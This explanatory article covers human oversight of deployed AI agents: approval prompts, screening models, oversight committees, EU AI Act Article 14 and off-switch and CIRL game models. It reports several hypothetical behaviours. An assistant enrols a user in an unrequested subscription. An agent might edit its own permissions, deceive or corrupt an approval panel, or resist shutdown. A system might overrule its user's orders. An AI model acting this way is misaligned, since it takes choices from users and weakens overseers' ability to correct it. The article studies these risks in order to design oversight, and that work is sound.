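# Overseeing a deployed AI through expert committees and human approval of its actions

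## What the arrangement is and how its parts fit together

Human oversight of a deployed AI system means that people monitor its behaviour and step in when it might cause harm. Pilots and nuclear-plant operators have overseen automatic machinery for decades, and the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. When an AI system acts on behalf of many people, oversight can combine two forms. People can approve or refuse single actions and rate or complain about past ones, while a standing committee of experts can monitor the whole system and change its rules or stop it.

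### Acting and answering

When someone asks a chatbot for a decent hotel in Lisbon, the chatbot names one and the person decides whether to book it. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by operating software for its user, books the hotel itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a conversation usually remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money that nobody intended to send.

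Agents of this kind are already consumer products. OpenAI says its personal agents, called dots, can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

Developers test agents before release, but they cannot test everything an agent will do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace this to the purpose of the product. People want an agent that can handle new tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. If an agent chooses among 20 kinds of action at each step, and a task takes ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion, even without counting the different websites and inboxes involved. Most of those sequences are nonsense and testers can skip them, but the sensible ones are still far too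 many to test. Testing whole sequences also costs much more than testing single replies, and Mitchell and colleagues think that most companies deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

The interfaces and tools that an agent relies on also change after release, as Chen and colleagues point out. An agent that passed every test in spring may encounter a checkout page in autumn that its testers never saw, so some of the checking has to happen while the system runs.

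### One purchase, from proposal to new rule

If an assistant pays, books, deletes and sends messages for a million users, and takes 20 actions a day for each of them, it takes 20 million actions a day. Nearly all of these are harmless, and there are far too many for people to read one by one. A million users is a realistic number, since Meta's Muse agent has over ten million, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

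Ana, one of the million users, tells the assistant to order a new water filter for her fridge. A shop sells the right filter for $39, or for $29 to customers who agree to buy another at that price every three months. The assistant picks the cheaper offer. This is a mild and well-meant case of overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The purchase is still a proposed action, one the assistant has chosen but not yet carried out.

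Software now has to sort the proposal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out one way to do this. The software first applies rules that forbid actions, which override all others, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and it sends anything neither set covers to a person. The people who write the rules consider whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. For example, the software would immediately let the AI read Ana's calendar or block a transfer of her savings to an unknown account, but would send a $29 purchase to Ana for approval.

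Some products use a second AI system, called a screening model, to help decide which actions may run and which a person must see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Harmless operations on a fixed list, such as reading a file, go ahead without screening, as do edits inside the user's own project. The screening model judges riskier actions. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the screening model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user.

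Ana's phone buzzes with a request from the approval channel, which sends a proposed action to a person who allows or refuses it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes according to the answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, works similarly for real purchases. According to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, the prompt shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and the user approves with a face or fingerprint scan before any money moves. Business Today writes that users can also set spending limits, but The Indian Express describes those limits as a plan. Ana's other errands need not wait for her decision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that identifies which planned actions depend on the paused one and lets the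 others continue.

Ana's answer now depends largely on how the prompt is worded. Most people would approve "Total: $29", which is accurate, but some of them would stop if the prompt said "$29 now, and $29 every three months until you cancel". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports the same problem among users of coding agents, whose prompts often show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Ana sees the short version and approves. The operator's log now contains her request, the proposal, the route it took, the text of the prompt and her answer.

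Three months later a second filter arrives, and Ana complains. The oversight committee receives a random sample of logged purchases, running totals (subscriptions started, and subscriptions cancelled within a week of the second delivery) and a summary of complaints. Suppose the assistant signs its user up for an unwanted subscription in one purchase out of 2,000. A user who buys one thing a week would see this happen about once in 38 years and think it was bad luck. Across a million such users, it would happen about 70 times a day. A random sample of 1,000 purchases would contain half a case on average, so the committee is more likely to learn of the problem from the complaints. It can then search the log for affected users who never noticed.

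The committee changes the rule so that any purchase that commits the user to later payments must go to the user for approval, however small the sum, with the later payments stated in the first line of the prompt. A committee can also loosen rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements for agents with a record of reliability.

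### Before, during and after

When Ana tapped the screen, she was reviewing an action before the agent took it. Only this kind of review can prevent a bad payment, but it protects her only if the request reaches her. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety documentation for an earlier agent, reports that OpenAI trained that agent to ask before it completed a purchase or sent an email. In the company's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in all of the financial transactions. Those rates are good, but whether the user got a say still depended on the agent's own behaviour, which is a reason to have separate rules or a separate model decide which actions need approval.

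Watching the assistant while it acts suits long jobs made of small steps. If it starts clearing 4,000 old emails and Ana sees it delete her tax receipts at number 50, she can stop it there. The same OpenAI agent had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive places such as a bank account, which paused the work whenever the user went idle or left the page. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for constant monitoring as a structural problem, since it defeats the autonomy people wanted from the agent. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that live supervision works only where the person understands what the system is doing and can intervene before the harm occurs, and some systems run too fast for anyone to do that.

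Reviewing actions afterwards takes fewer resources and is less hurried. It can correct a calendar entry, but it cannot unsend a message. *AI Agents Under EU Law* applies this to payments, emails to third parties and changes to live databases. Where an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk, it says, the system needs a confirmation step or some other way to intervene in real time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that when an agent commits an irreversible act and then asks, the user has been notified but has no control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that switching an agent off or rolling back its work may not help once it has done something irreversible. Review afterwards can still protect later users, who get a better prompt after Ana has paid for a filter she did not want.

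### The approver and the committee

The person who approves an action is responsible for that action, while the committee is responsible for the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, illustrate this division with a hospital tool that checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who spots a wrong result overrides it for that patient, and the hospital's radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. Neither could do the other's job, because the committee would meet too late to help an individual patient, and the radiologist sees too few cases to know that the tool does badly on a group such as very old patients.

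Manheim and Homewood would use different words for the two. They reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent a failure, in advance or in real time, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. Most other writers call all of it oversight. The distinction matters for committees because, on Manheim and Homewood's account, oversight can prevent harm only through some control. The committee in the example never handles a purchase itself, so its decision about subscriptions has no effect until an engineer turns it into a rule and the software enforces the rule.

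Ana wants to buy a filter, and on the same screen she has to check for the assistant's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues regard this double role as a central difficulty with present-day agents. The company could pay trained staff to approve purchases in her place. They would recognize the tricks of subscription sellers, but they wouldn't know whether Ana minded a subscription.

There is also a risk that people in each role will rely on the other to catch problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that responsibility could be lost between two people who were both formally in charge of oversight. The same could happen with the assistant on a larger scale, because Ana assumes that the company has vetted whatever reaches her phone, while the committee assumes that users read the prompts.

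### Four terms for how review fails

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Ana reads her first few prompts of the week carefully, then taps through the next 30, and the subscription prompt comes right after those. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own screening model, which did much better. Fatigue also makes approvals less useful as evidence for the committee. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a log full of approvals may reflect habit or hurry and be a poor guide to whether users are content.

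Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. For example, the assistant labels the $29 offer "best price", and Ana approves it even though she has another shop's page open showing $24. Fatigue sets in only after many requests, while automation bias can affect the first one, so fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but might not reduce automation bias.

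The remaining terms are rates, and they apply to both people and screening models. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 purchases, of which 20 are harmful. A screening model flags 15 of the 20 and lets five through, so its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that get past it, is 25%. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 harmless purchases, so its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is 5%. A person must then review 514 purchases, of which only 15, about 3%, are harmful. When harmful actions are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate is enough to cause approval fatigue.

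Reducing false alarms tends to increase misses, and vice versa. The screening model in Anthropic's engineering account makes a quick first pass that flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second pass over the flagged actions cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic measured that 17% on only 52 real cases of overreach, so it is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 10% to 30%.

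### What the evidence has to settle

The arrangement's success depends on whether reviewers notice bad actions, whether they can answer in time, and whether anyone has the power to act on what they notice.

A reviewer can look at an approval prompt and still miss a problem. Gaube and colleagues divide noticing into having the right information, picking out the part that matters, and reading that part correctly. Ana's approval failed at the first step because the prompt never mentioned the later payments, and more reviewers would not have helped her. Manheim and Homewood similarly observe that a second look can catch a slip, but not a type of failure that none of the reviewers understands.

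Each role has a different amount of time. Ana has perhaps a minute before the delay makes her wish she had bought the filter herself. The committee has weeks, but about 70 more users get an unwanted subscription each day it deliberates.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Ana might need a button that says "buy it once, without the subscription", because if she can only approve or refuse, refusing leaves her with no filter. The committee needs authority over the rules and the off switch. If it can only advise a company that earns a commission on subscriptions, it could read every complaint about the filters within a day and still change nothing.

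## Design choices in published proposals and rules

Someone decided that Ana's prompt would offer just "approve" and "refuse", and someone will decide whether the committee can order a change or only suggest one. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have made these choices differently in their published proposals and rules. Every option has drawbacks, usually delay, expense or missed mistakes.

### Which actions need approval

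*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule. The agent must ask a person whenever

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B.

Here p is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest probability the operator will accept, and B is the sum the agent may spend without asking. Meeting any one condition triggers a prompt, so adding a condition can only increase the number of prompts.

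Much depends on how the operator defines the terms. Suppose B is $50, and the operator treats purchases as reversible because shops take returns. Ana's filter costs $29 today, so the assistant buys it without asking, even though the subscription will cost her $116 in the first year. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so the assistant would have to ask before buying the filter, but also before buying every carton of milk. The probability p is a weak safeguard if the agent supplies the estimate, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

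A spending limit also doesn't account for harm to other people. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested a broader test, a "leash" that makes an AI ask for human approval before it takes any consequential action. His examples are a transaction of sufficiently high value and a step that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone. Firing someone might cost a company nothing that day and so pass any spending limit. But the test is vague. Turning down a party invitation also affects a person, so someone has to decide which effects count as significant.

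*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and web-browsing agents work together, uses a language model to judge which actions need human approval. The model is given examples: submitting a form, sending an email or typing sensitive information needs approval, while an ordinary search query does not. When the model is unsure, it must request approval. This approach can handle actions that nobody thought to list, but it also interrupts users more often, and most doubtful actions turn out to be harmless.

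Whether an agent needs approval can also depend on where it writes. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform where agents help scientists run computing jobs, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that the agent's own settings are stored there. An agent that could edit its own permissions could remove the approval step, so even a tiny, easily reversed edit to those settings should require approval. Software can apply this rule without judging what an edit means, but for the same reason, an agent could ruin a scientist's data inside the project folder without triggering a prompt.

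Designers must also choose how finely to sort actions for approval, whatever test they use. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), several products set permissions for a whole tool, regardless of the exact command. A $3 payment and a $3,000 payment then get the same treatment. Finer categories would separate them, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that very fine ones make the sorting software a burden to maintain.

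### Who answers, and what they see

An operator can require both the user, who knows what she wants, and trained staff, who know the tricks sellers use, to answer an approval request. This takes twice the labour and makes the agent wait for the slower person.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

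Schulman was more concerned with how well reviewers understand an action than with how many reviewers there are. His leash proposal requires the person approving an action to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just press "OK". The AI might therefore have to teach the person the background and then give them a quiz. If the assistant had asked Ana how much she would pay for filters over the next year, she would probably have noticed the subscription.

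However, the assistant would write both the lesson and the quiz. If it treats the later payments as a minor detail, it will leave them out of both, and Ana will get full marks without learning about them. This kind of quiz can show that a person has understood the AI's account of an action, but not that the account is complete or true. An operator could have a second system or a human expert write the questions, at extra cost.

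Schulman raised two objections to his own idea. The first was that the leash slows things down, so there will be a lot of pressure to remove it. The second, which he thought more serious, was that once regulators are involved, they will feel pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. He cited New York's subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Each job category could lobby in the same way, and much of the benefit of AI would disappear.

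The two objections reinforce each other. Suppose a lesson and quiz take five minutes, and two of the assistant's 20 daily actions count as consequential. Ana then spends ten minutes a day on approvals, which she might accept for safety. If lobbying extends the definition to all 20, she spends an hour and 40 minutes and would be better off running her own errands.

Designers also choose which answers the reviewer can give. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes allow-or-deny as the minimal interface. Its example of a richer one is LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, where the reviewer can approve, edit or reject. With an edit option, Ana could remove the subscription and still get her filter. But editing takes longer than tapping and requires her to know what to change.

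### Approving a plan instead of each action

People can also approve overall plans rather than individual steps. Drexler proposes this in *The Open Agency Model* for large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts it with a single AI agent that plans and acts by itself and may form plans that outsiders can't read. In his "open agency", several AI models draft competing plans, and other systems criticise and compare them. Separate agents carry out the selected plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions.

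Drexler notes that the same pattern suits everyday tasks such as travel planning. One model could suggest three trips, and another could point out that the cheapest allows only 40 minutes to change planes. A booking agent would then reserve only the trip the traveller picked. Unlike Ana, the traveller sees alternatives and criticism before committing.

One commenter on Drexler's post doubted that such an arrangement would be fast or cheap enough for many economic uses. Another replied that AI models could do the evaluating, letting the process run in real time with perhaps 10 to 20 times the computing hardware. The first commenter then realised he had misread the plan as requiring people to take part in every decision. This is an awkward trade-off, because the speed depends on taking people out of individual decisions. The first commenter also worried that well-behaved components might still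 form a badly behaved whole, for example if they all came under pressure to win larger budgets.

A related proposal ends with a vote. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes a plan for AI powerful enough to change the world. It runs roughly as follows:

- People and AI systems build a scientific model of the world that people can understand.
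- AI services help the stakeholders, the people with a say in the system, to express what they want in the model's formal language.
- Software searches for policies, meaning general plans of action for the AI, and calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each one. It then selects a compromise that nobody could improve on for one stakeholder without making another worse off.
- The stakeholders receive reports on that policy and on how the world would probably develop without it. They decide whether to deploy it, for instance by a weighted majority vote.

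Voting on a policy spares everyone a stream of approval prompts, but voters must judge a great deal at once, since davidad suggests that the approved policy might run for decades. He would support their judgement with mathematical proofs that the policy stays within safe bounds. The proofs would hold relative to a world model, so voters would also have to trust that the model includes whatever could go badly wrong. A commenter called the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than our own. In March 2024, davidad added a note that later work had made the draft largely outdated.

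### When nobody answers

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for companies that run AI agents, treats a missing answer as a separate outcome from approval or rejection. An approved action continues and a rejected one ends. If the time limit passes without an answer, for example because the approver is asleep, the software either ends the action or holds it, and the organisation chooses which.

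Ending the action is simple, but the user loses the work. For long jobs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends holding the action instead, which preserves the work. The agent pauses, notifies the person by email or chat, and resumes when approval comes. The facts may change during the wait. If the fare for a $200 flight rises to $340 overnight and Ana approves the original request at breakfast, the software should ask her again, because she never agreed to the new price.

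An operator could also treat silence as consent. Jobs would finish on time, but inattentive users, who most need protection from bad purchases, would get the least because they would approve everything by default.

Doing nothing can be harmful. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* would require approval before an agent permanently blocks a bank account. If a thief is emptying the account at 3 a.m. and the responsible manager doesn't answer, the theft continues whether the system ends the request or holds it. A bank could let the agent freeze the account for a few hours without approval and reserve the permanent block for a person. But some honest customers would then have their cards declined, for example at a petrol station in the middle of the night.

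### Whether an answer binds

An approval binds the agent if the agent cannot act without it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* does this by separating the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. Schulman's leash is weaker because the AI model itself enforces the limit. This approach is easier to add to an existing product, and Schulman thought current alignment techniques could probably achieve it. But the restriction can fail for the same reasons as the rest of the model's behaviour, so a model that misreads Ana's request may also misread the rule about when to ask her.

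A committee's decisions can be advisory or binding. An advisory committee is easy for a company to accept, but also easy to ignore. A committee with binding powers can stop a harmful practice over the company's objections, but it can also stop a useful service by mistake, and the company's staff may share less information with it. A company could combine the two by making orders to pause a feature binding for two weeks and treating everything else as advice. That would limit the damage from a mistaken order, though a company determined to keep the feature could wait out the two weeks.

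### Approval as a training signal

An approval can affect only the action under review, or it can also change how the system behaves later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a mild version of the second option, in which software adds the person's correction to the text the agent is working from so the agent can revise its plan. A developer could go further and use approvals as rewards when training the next version of the system.

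Training the assistant on approvals could teach it what people like, so that it proposes fewer bad purchases, but could also teach it how to get approved. Ana, for example, accepted the short prompt that left out the later payments. Training on thousands of similar approvals would reward the assistant for writing prompts that omit unwelcome facts, even though nobody intended that.

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, proposes controlling AI mainly through its reward. The post, *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Every few days, the AI receives a penalty of −1 unless a panel of people votes to cancel the penalty. The post suggests requiring, for example, more than 90% of the panel to agree. A successful vote replaces the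 penalty with 0 and adds a reward of +1. Panel members commit to voting for cancellation if and only if the AI has done nothing horrible.

Over 100 rounds, an AI that behaved well would score +100. One that killed the panel would score −100, because nobody would be left to cancel the penalties. One that disabled the penalty but couldn't forge the reward would score 0. Good behaviour therefore scores highest, as long as the AI can't fake or manipulate the votes. The author adds that the signals must outweigh everything else the AI cares about without making it paralysed or fanatical. Nobody in the discussion explains how to find that balance.

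A commenter objected that a very capable AI might target the panel itself, corrupting its members or deceiving them at least as well as the most skilled human manipulators could. It might also do things that look good, and even are good, but make later misdeeds easier to hide. The author replied that the panel could be large and carefully chosen, so the AI would need to win over almost all of its members, which would make an attempt very risky. Members could also meet in person and be interrogated to check that nobody had compromised them.

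This reply works better against bribery than against deception. An AI would have to bribe 20 members one by one, and any of them could report the attempt. But one convincing false report could mislead all 20 at once, and an interrogator would find them all honest. A high threshold also lets a few members penalise an AI that has behaved well.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

In *PegasusAI Studio* the user decides how much freedom an agent has. At the default level, called "approve", the agent must ask before it submits any computing job, while at "autopilot" it never asks. This suits scientists who know their own projects, but a user who is tired of prompts can switch them all off even if the agent has not become more reliable.

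Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which also advises relaxing requirements for reliable agents, recommends that people make decisions at fixed checkpoints because agents now carry out chains of actions too long for people to approve each one. The operator chooses the checkpoints according to the action's risk, its sensitivity and whether anyone can undo it. Between checkpoints, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Singapore's framework for agents, which the document cites, lists high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set as occasions for human approval.

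The principle leaves developers to judge from performance data when to give an agent more freedom, which can require a lot of data. Suppose the operator wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one purchase in 2,000 brings an unwanted subscription before letting the assistant buy things unprompted. If the true rate were exactly one in 2,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no unwanted subscriptions in 6,000 purchases. The operator therefore needs about 6,000 purchases without an unwanted subscription, which would take Ana about 115 years at one purchase a week.

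A million users would make that many purchases in about an hour, but somebody would still have to check them for problems, and Ana didn't discover her subscription for three months. The record also covers only the kind of work the agent has already done, so six thousand grocery orders are weak evidence of how it would handle a mortgage payment. A major update can also replace the system that produced the record.

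Operators must also be able to take back an agent's autonomy easily. The Singapore document recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing or isolating it to shutting it off. A mild response lets an operator act on a suspicion without cutting off a million users. But an operator with mild options will be tempted to choose the mildest every time, especially when the service is making money.

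### What Article 14 requires, and doubts about the stop button

Article 14 turns some of these choices into legal duties. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
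- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law postponed it. A shopping assistant like Ana's would probably fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not apply to its operator even after 2028.

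*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether the required tools suit agents. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, but agents often work in situations nobody foresaw. A rollback can't undo an irreversible action because there is no safe earlier state to return to.

The first of these doubts applies mainly to automatic switches. A person with a stop button can press it for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand, if she is watching and can tell that something is wrong. But *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 relies on people being able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and on its actions being technically possible to halt or reverse. The paper considers both hard to achieve in practice. Even a prompt halt can leave a task half finished. If Ana presses stop after the assistant has cancelled her old flight but before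 it has booked the new one, she has no flight.

The law may also leave a gap in how it divides responsibility. The company that supplies a system must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the customer to apply. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the customer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if serious risks arise, but the Act does not clearly oblige the customer to apply the specified measures. For example, a supplier could recommend that a recruiter check every rejection, and an employer might legally do much less.

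### Who appoints and pays the committee

Article 14 gives powers to individuals and does not mention a standing committee. For companies that want one, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper appeared after several failures had shown how hard such boards are to design.

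The company can appoint the committee members itself. This is the quickest method and makes it easier for members to get access to the system and its staff. But the company can also decline to reappoint anyone who causes trouble, and real boards have varied a lot in their independence. The LessWrong post suggests that members might choose their own successors, mainly to stop the AI from placing itself or an ally on the committee. This would also prevent the company from choosing members. Over time, though, members may keep choosing people who think as they do, and users would have no say.

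In davidad's proposal, stakeholders vote directly, so nobody has to appoint a committee to represent them. Somebody must still decide who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each vote carries. For the shopping assistant, users clearly have a stake, as do honest shops that lose customers to subscription sellers. The subscription sellers may have one too.

If the company sets the committee's budget each year, it can undermine even a committee with strong formal powers by cutting the budget after an unwelcome decision. Fixing the budget for five years removes that threat, but it also protects a committee that has stopped doing its job. The committee needs enough money to employ people who can search the logs themselves. Otherwise it depends on the company's summaries, which could easily include total sales and complaints but leave out how many users cancelled a subscription within a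 week of the second delivery.

Schulman introduced his leash as "deeply flawed in its own ways". The designers of *PegasusAI Studio* learned where to put their prompts only after they began running the system. Published proposals show which arrangements are conceivable, but finding out whether they work takes models, experiments and records of use.

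## Mathematical models of approval and of committee votes

An approval prompt takes some of Ana's time whether or not it prevents a bad purchase. Mathematical models can weigh that time against the harm prevented, and can estimate how often a committee of fallible members will vote the right way. The results depend heavily on a few simple assumptions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI system would have a reason to let a person turn it off. Their model also fits a request for approval. The system is considering one action and has three options:

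- It can act at once. The person then gets U, the value of the action to her, which may be negative.
- It can stop, which is worth 0.
- It can put the action to the person, who either allows it (worth U) or refuses it (worth 0).

The system is designed to get the best result for the person, but only she knows U, the value to her of its proposed action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) therefore treats U as a random variable, a quantity that could take several values with different probabilities. E[U] is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities, and max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0.

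Without asking, the system should act if the action is good on average and stop otherwise, which earns max(E[U], 0). If it asks someone who judges perfectly, she allows the action only when U is positive, which earns E[max(U, 0)] on average. Asking therefore gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, because a perfect judge overrules the system's own choice only when that improves the result. It is zero if the system already knows whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a system has a reason to accept human control as long as it is unsure what people want and those people choose well.

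### What a fallible reviewer is worth

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −20, and the reviewer misjudges an action of either kind with probability e. On average, she refuses a fraction e of the good actions and allows a fraction e of the bad ones.

If 60% of the proposed actions are good, acting at once scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so a system that couldn't ask should stop and score 0. Asking scores 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e, on average. This is better than stopping even with a poor reviewer, as long as the reviewer's error rate e is below 43%.

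If the developer improves the system until 90% of its proposals are good, acting at once earns 9 − 2 = 7. Asking a reviewer with error rate e earns 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below 18%. A reviewer who errs 30% of the time would therefore do more harm than good. Out of 100 proposals, she would stop seven of the ten bad ones, saving 140, but she would also refuse 27 good ones, losing 270. If 99% of proposals were good, her error rate would have to be below 2% for her review to help.

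Delay and the reviewer's time make asking for approval less worthwhile. If together they subtract 1 from the value of each request, the limit on e falls from 43% to 36% for the first system and from 18% to 9% for the second. If they subtract 2, asking about the second system gains nothing even with a perfect reviewer. As an AI system improves, its reviewers must improve too for asking them to stay worthwhile.

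However, this conclusion depends on how much harm a bad action does. If a bad action costs 1,000 instead of 20, acting without asking loses money on average even when 99% of proposals are good, and asking is worthwhile if the reviewer errs less than about half the time. This supports rules that require approval only for large sums and irreversible actions.

Whether to ask a person for approval also depends on the kind of mistake she makes. Someone tired of approval requests tends to approve everything, so she misses bad actions but refuses few good ones. If she refuses no good actions, asking her about the second system gains 2 × (1 − m), where m is her miss rate, minus the loss from making the request. If that loss is 1, she is worth asking only if she catches more than half the bad actions.

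Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the chance that a person allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to that person and a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone with a β of 10 would wrongly refuse 27% of actions worth +10 but wrongly allow only 12% of those worth −20. The assumption seems reasonable if the person can see what is at stake. But Ana's prompt left out the later payments, so she would have been no more likely to notice a $290 subscription than a $29 one.

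Some people shouldn't be asked for approval. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In the model, a designer can make the system ask more often by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Beyond a certain point, this also makes the system less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

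### Repeated requests

The original game has one round and asking is free. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* changes both assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which an AI learns what a person wants while helping her.)

In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds. Action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1, but the system doesn't know either value. It proposes A, and the person tells it to shut down. A system that maximises the total value would stay on, because it has 99 rounds left in which to propose B. The proposed fix is a third answer, "wait", which refuses the proposal without turning the system off. A system that gets a shutdown order when "wait" was available can conclude that no other action would help. Approval prompts could make the same distinction with one button for "not this purchase" and another for "stop shopping for me".

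The post also gives the example of a person who wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time. A system that accounts for these mistakes may sometimes ignore her orders. She is more likely to make mistakes when judging a long plan with many branches, which is a problem for proposals to have people approve whole plans. She could judge small steps more accurately, but there would be many more of them. Another example in the post is a household robot that, before picking up a mug or touching a couch cushion, asks whether it should shut itself off. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless.

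*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a repeated game in which the AI chooses between acting and asking, and learns to ask when the risk is high. But waiting for an answer can put an AI at a greater disadvantage when it has competitors. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AI systems still defer to people when several systems interact. For example, if two assistants are trying to book the last seat on a flight, the one that waits for approval loses it, so both have a reason to book before asking.

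### Systems that think they know better

If people make mistakes, a system might do better by sometimes overruling them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a system that uses a person's orders to estimate what she wants. It then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if that differs from her latest order. Suppose Ana always buys unscented detergent and one day taps the scented one by accident. An assistant that has learned her habits would buy the unscented one anyway, whereas an obedient assistant would follow the mistaken order.

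Milli and colleagues proved that, if the system's model of the person is correct, the best system of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better whenever the person isn't perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more the system can eventually gain, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

In their next simulations, the system had an incorrect list of the things the person cares about. When the list contained irrelevant items, the system obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a purely obedient one. When items were missing, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the purely obedient one. For example, an assistant that tracks price and delivery time, but has no concept of being tied to a seller, would treat Ana's refusal of a $29 subscription as a mistake and might buy it anyway, believing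 this helped her.

Milli and colleagues recommend leaning towards obedience for now. They also propose a test in which the system obeys at first and checks how often its own estimate would have led to the same choices. If the choices often differ, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that such a test would miss. Suppose the assistant's software treats "buy once" and "buy with a subscription" as the same action, "buy". The assistant would predict Ana's choices perfectly throughout the trial, then start buying subscriptions.

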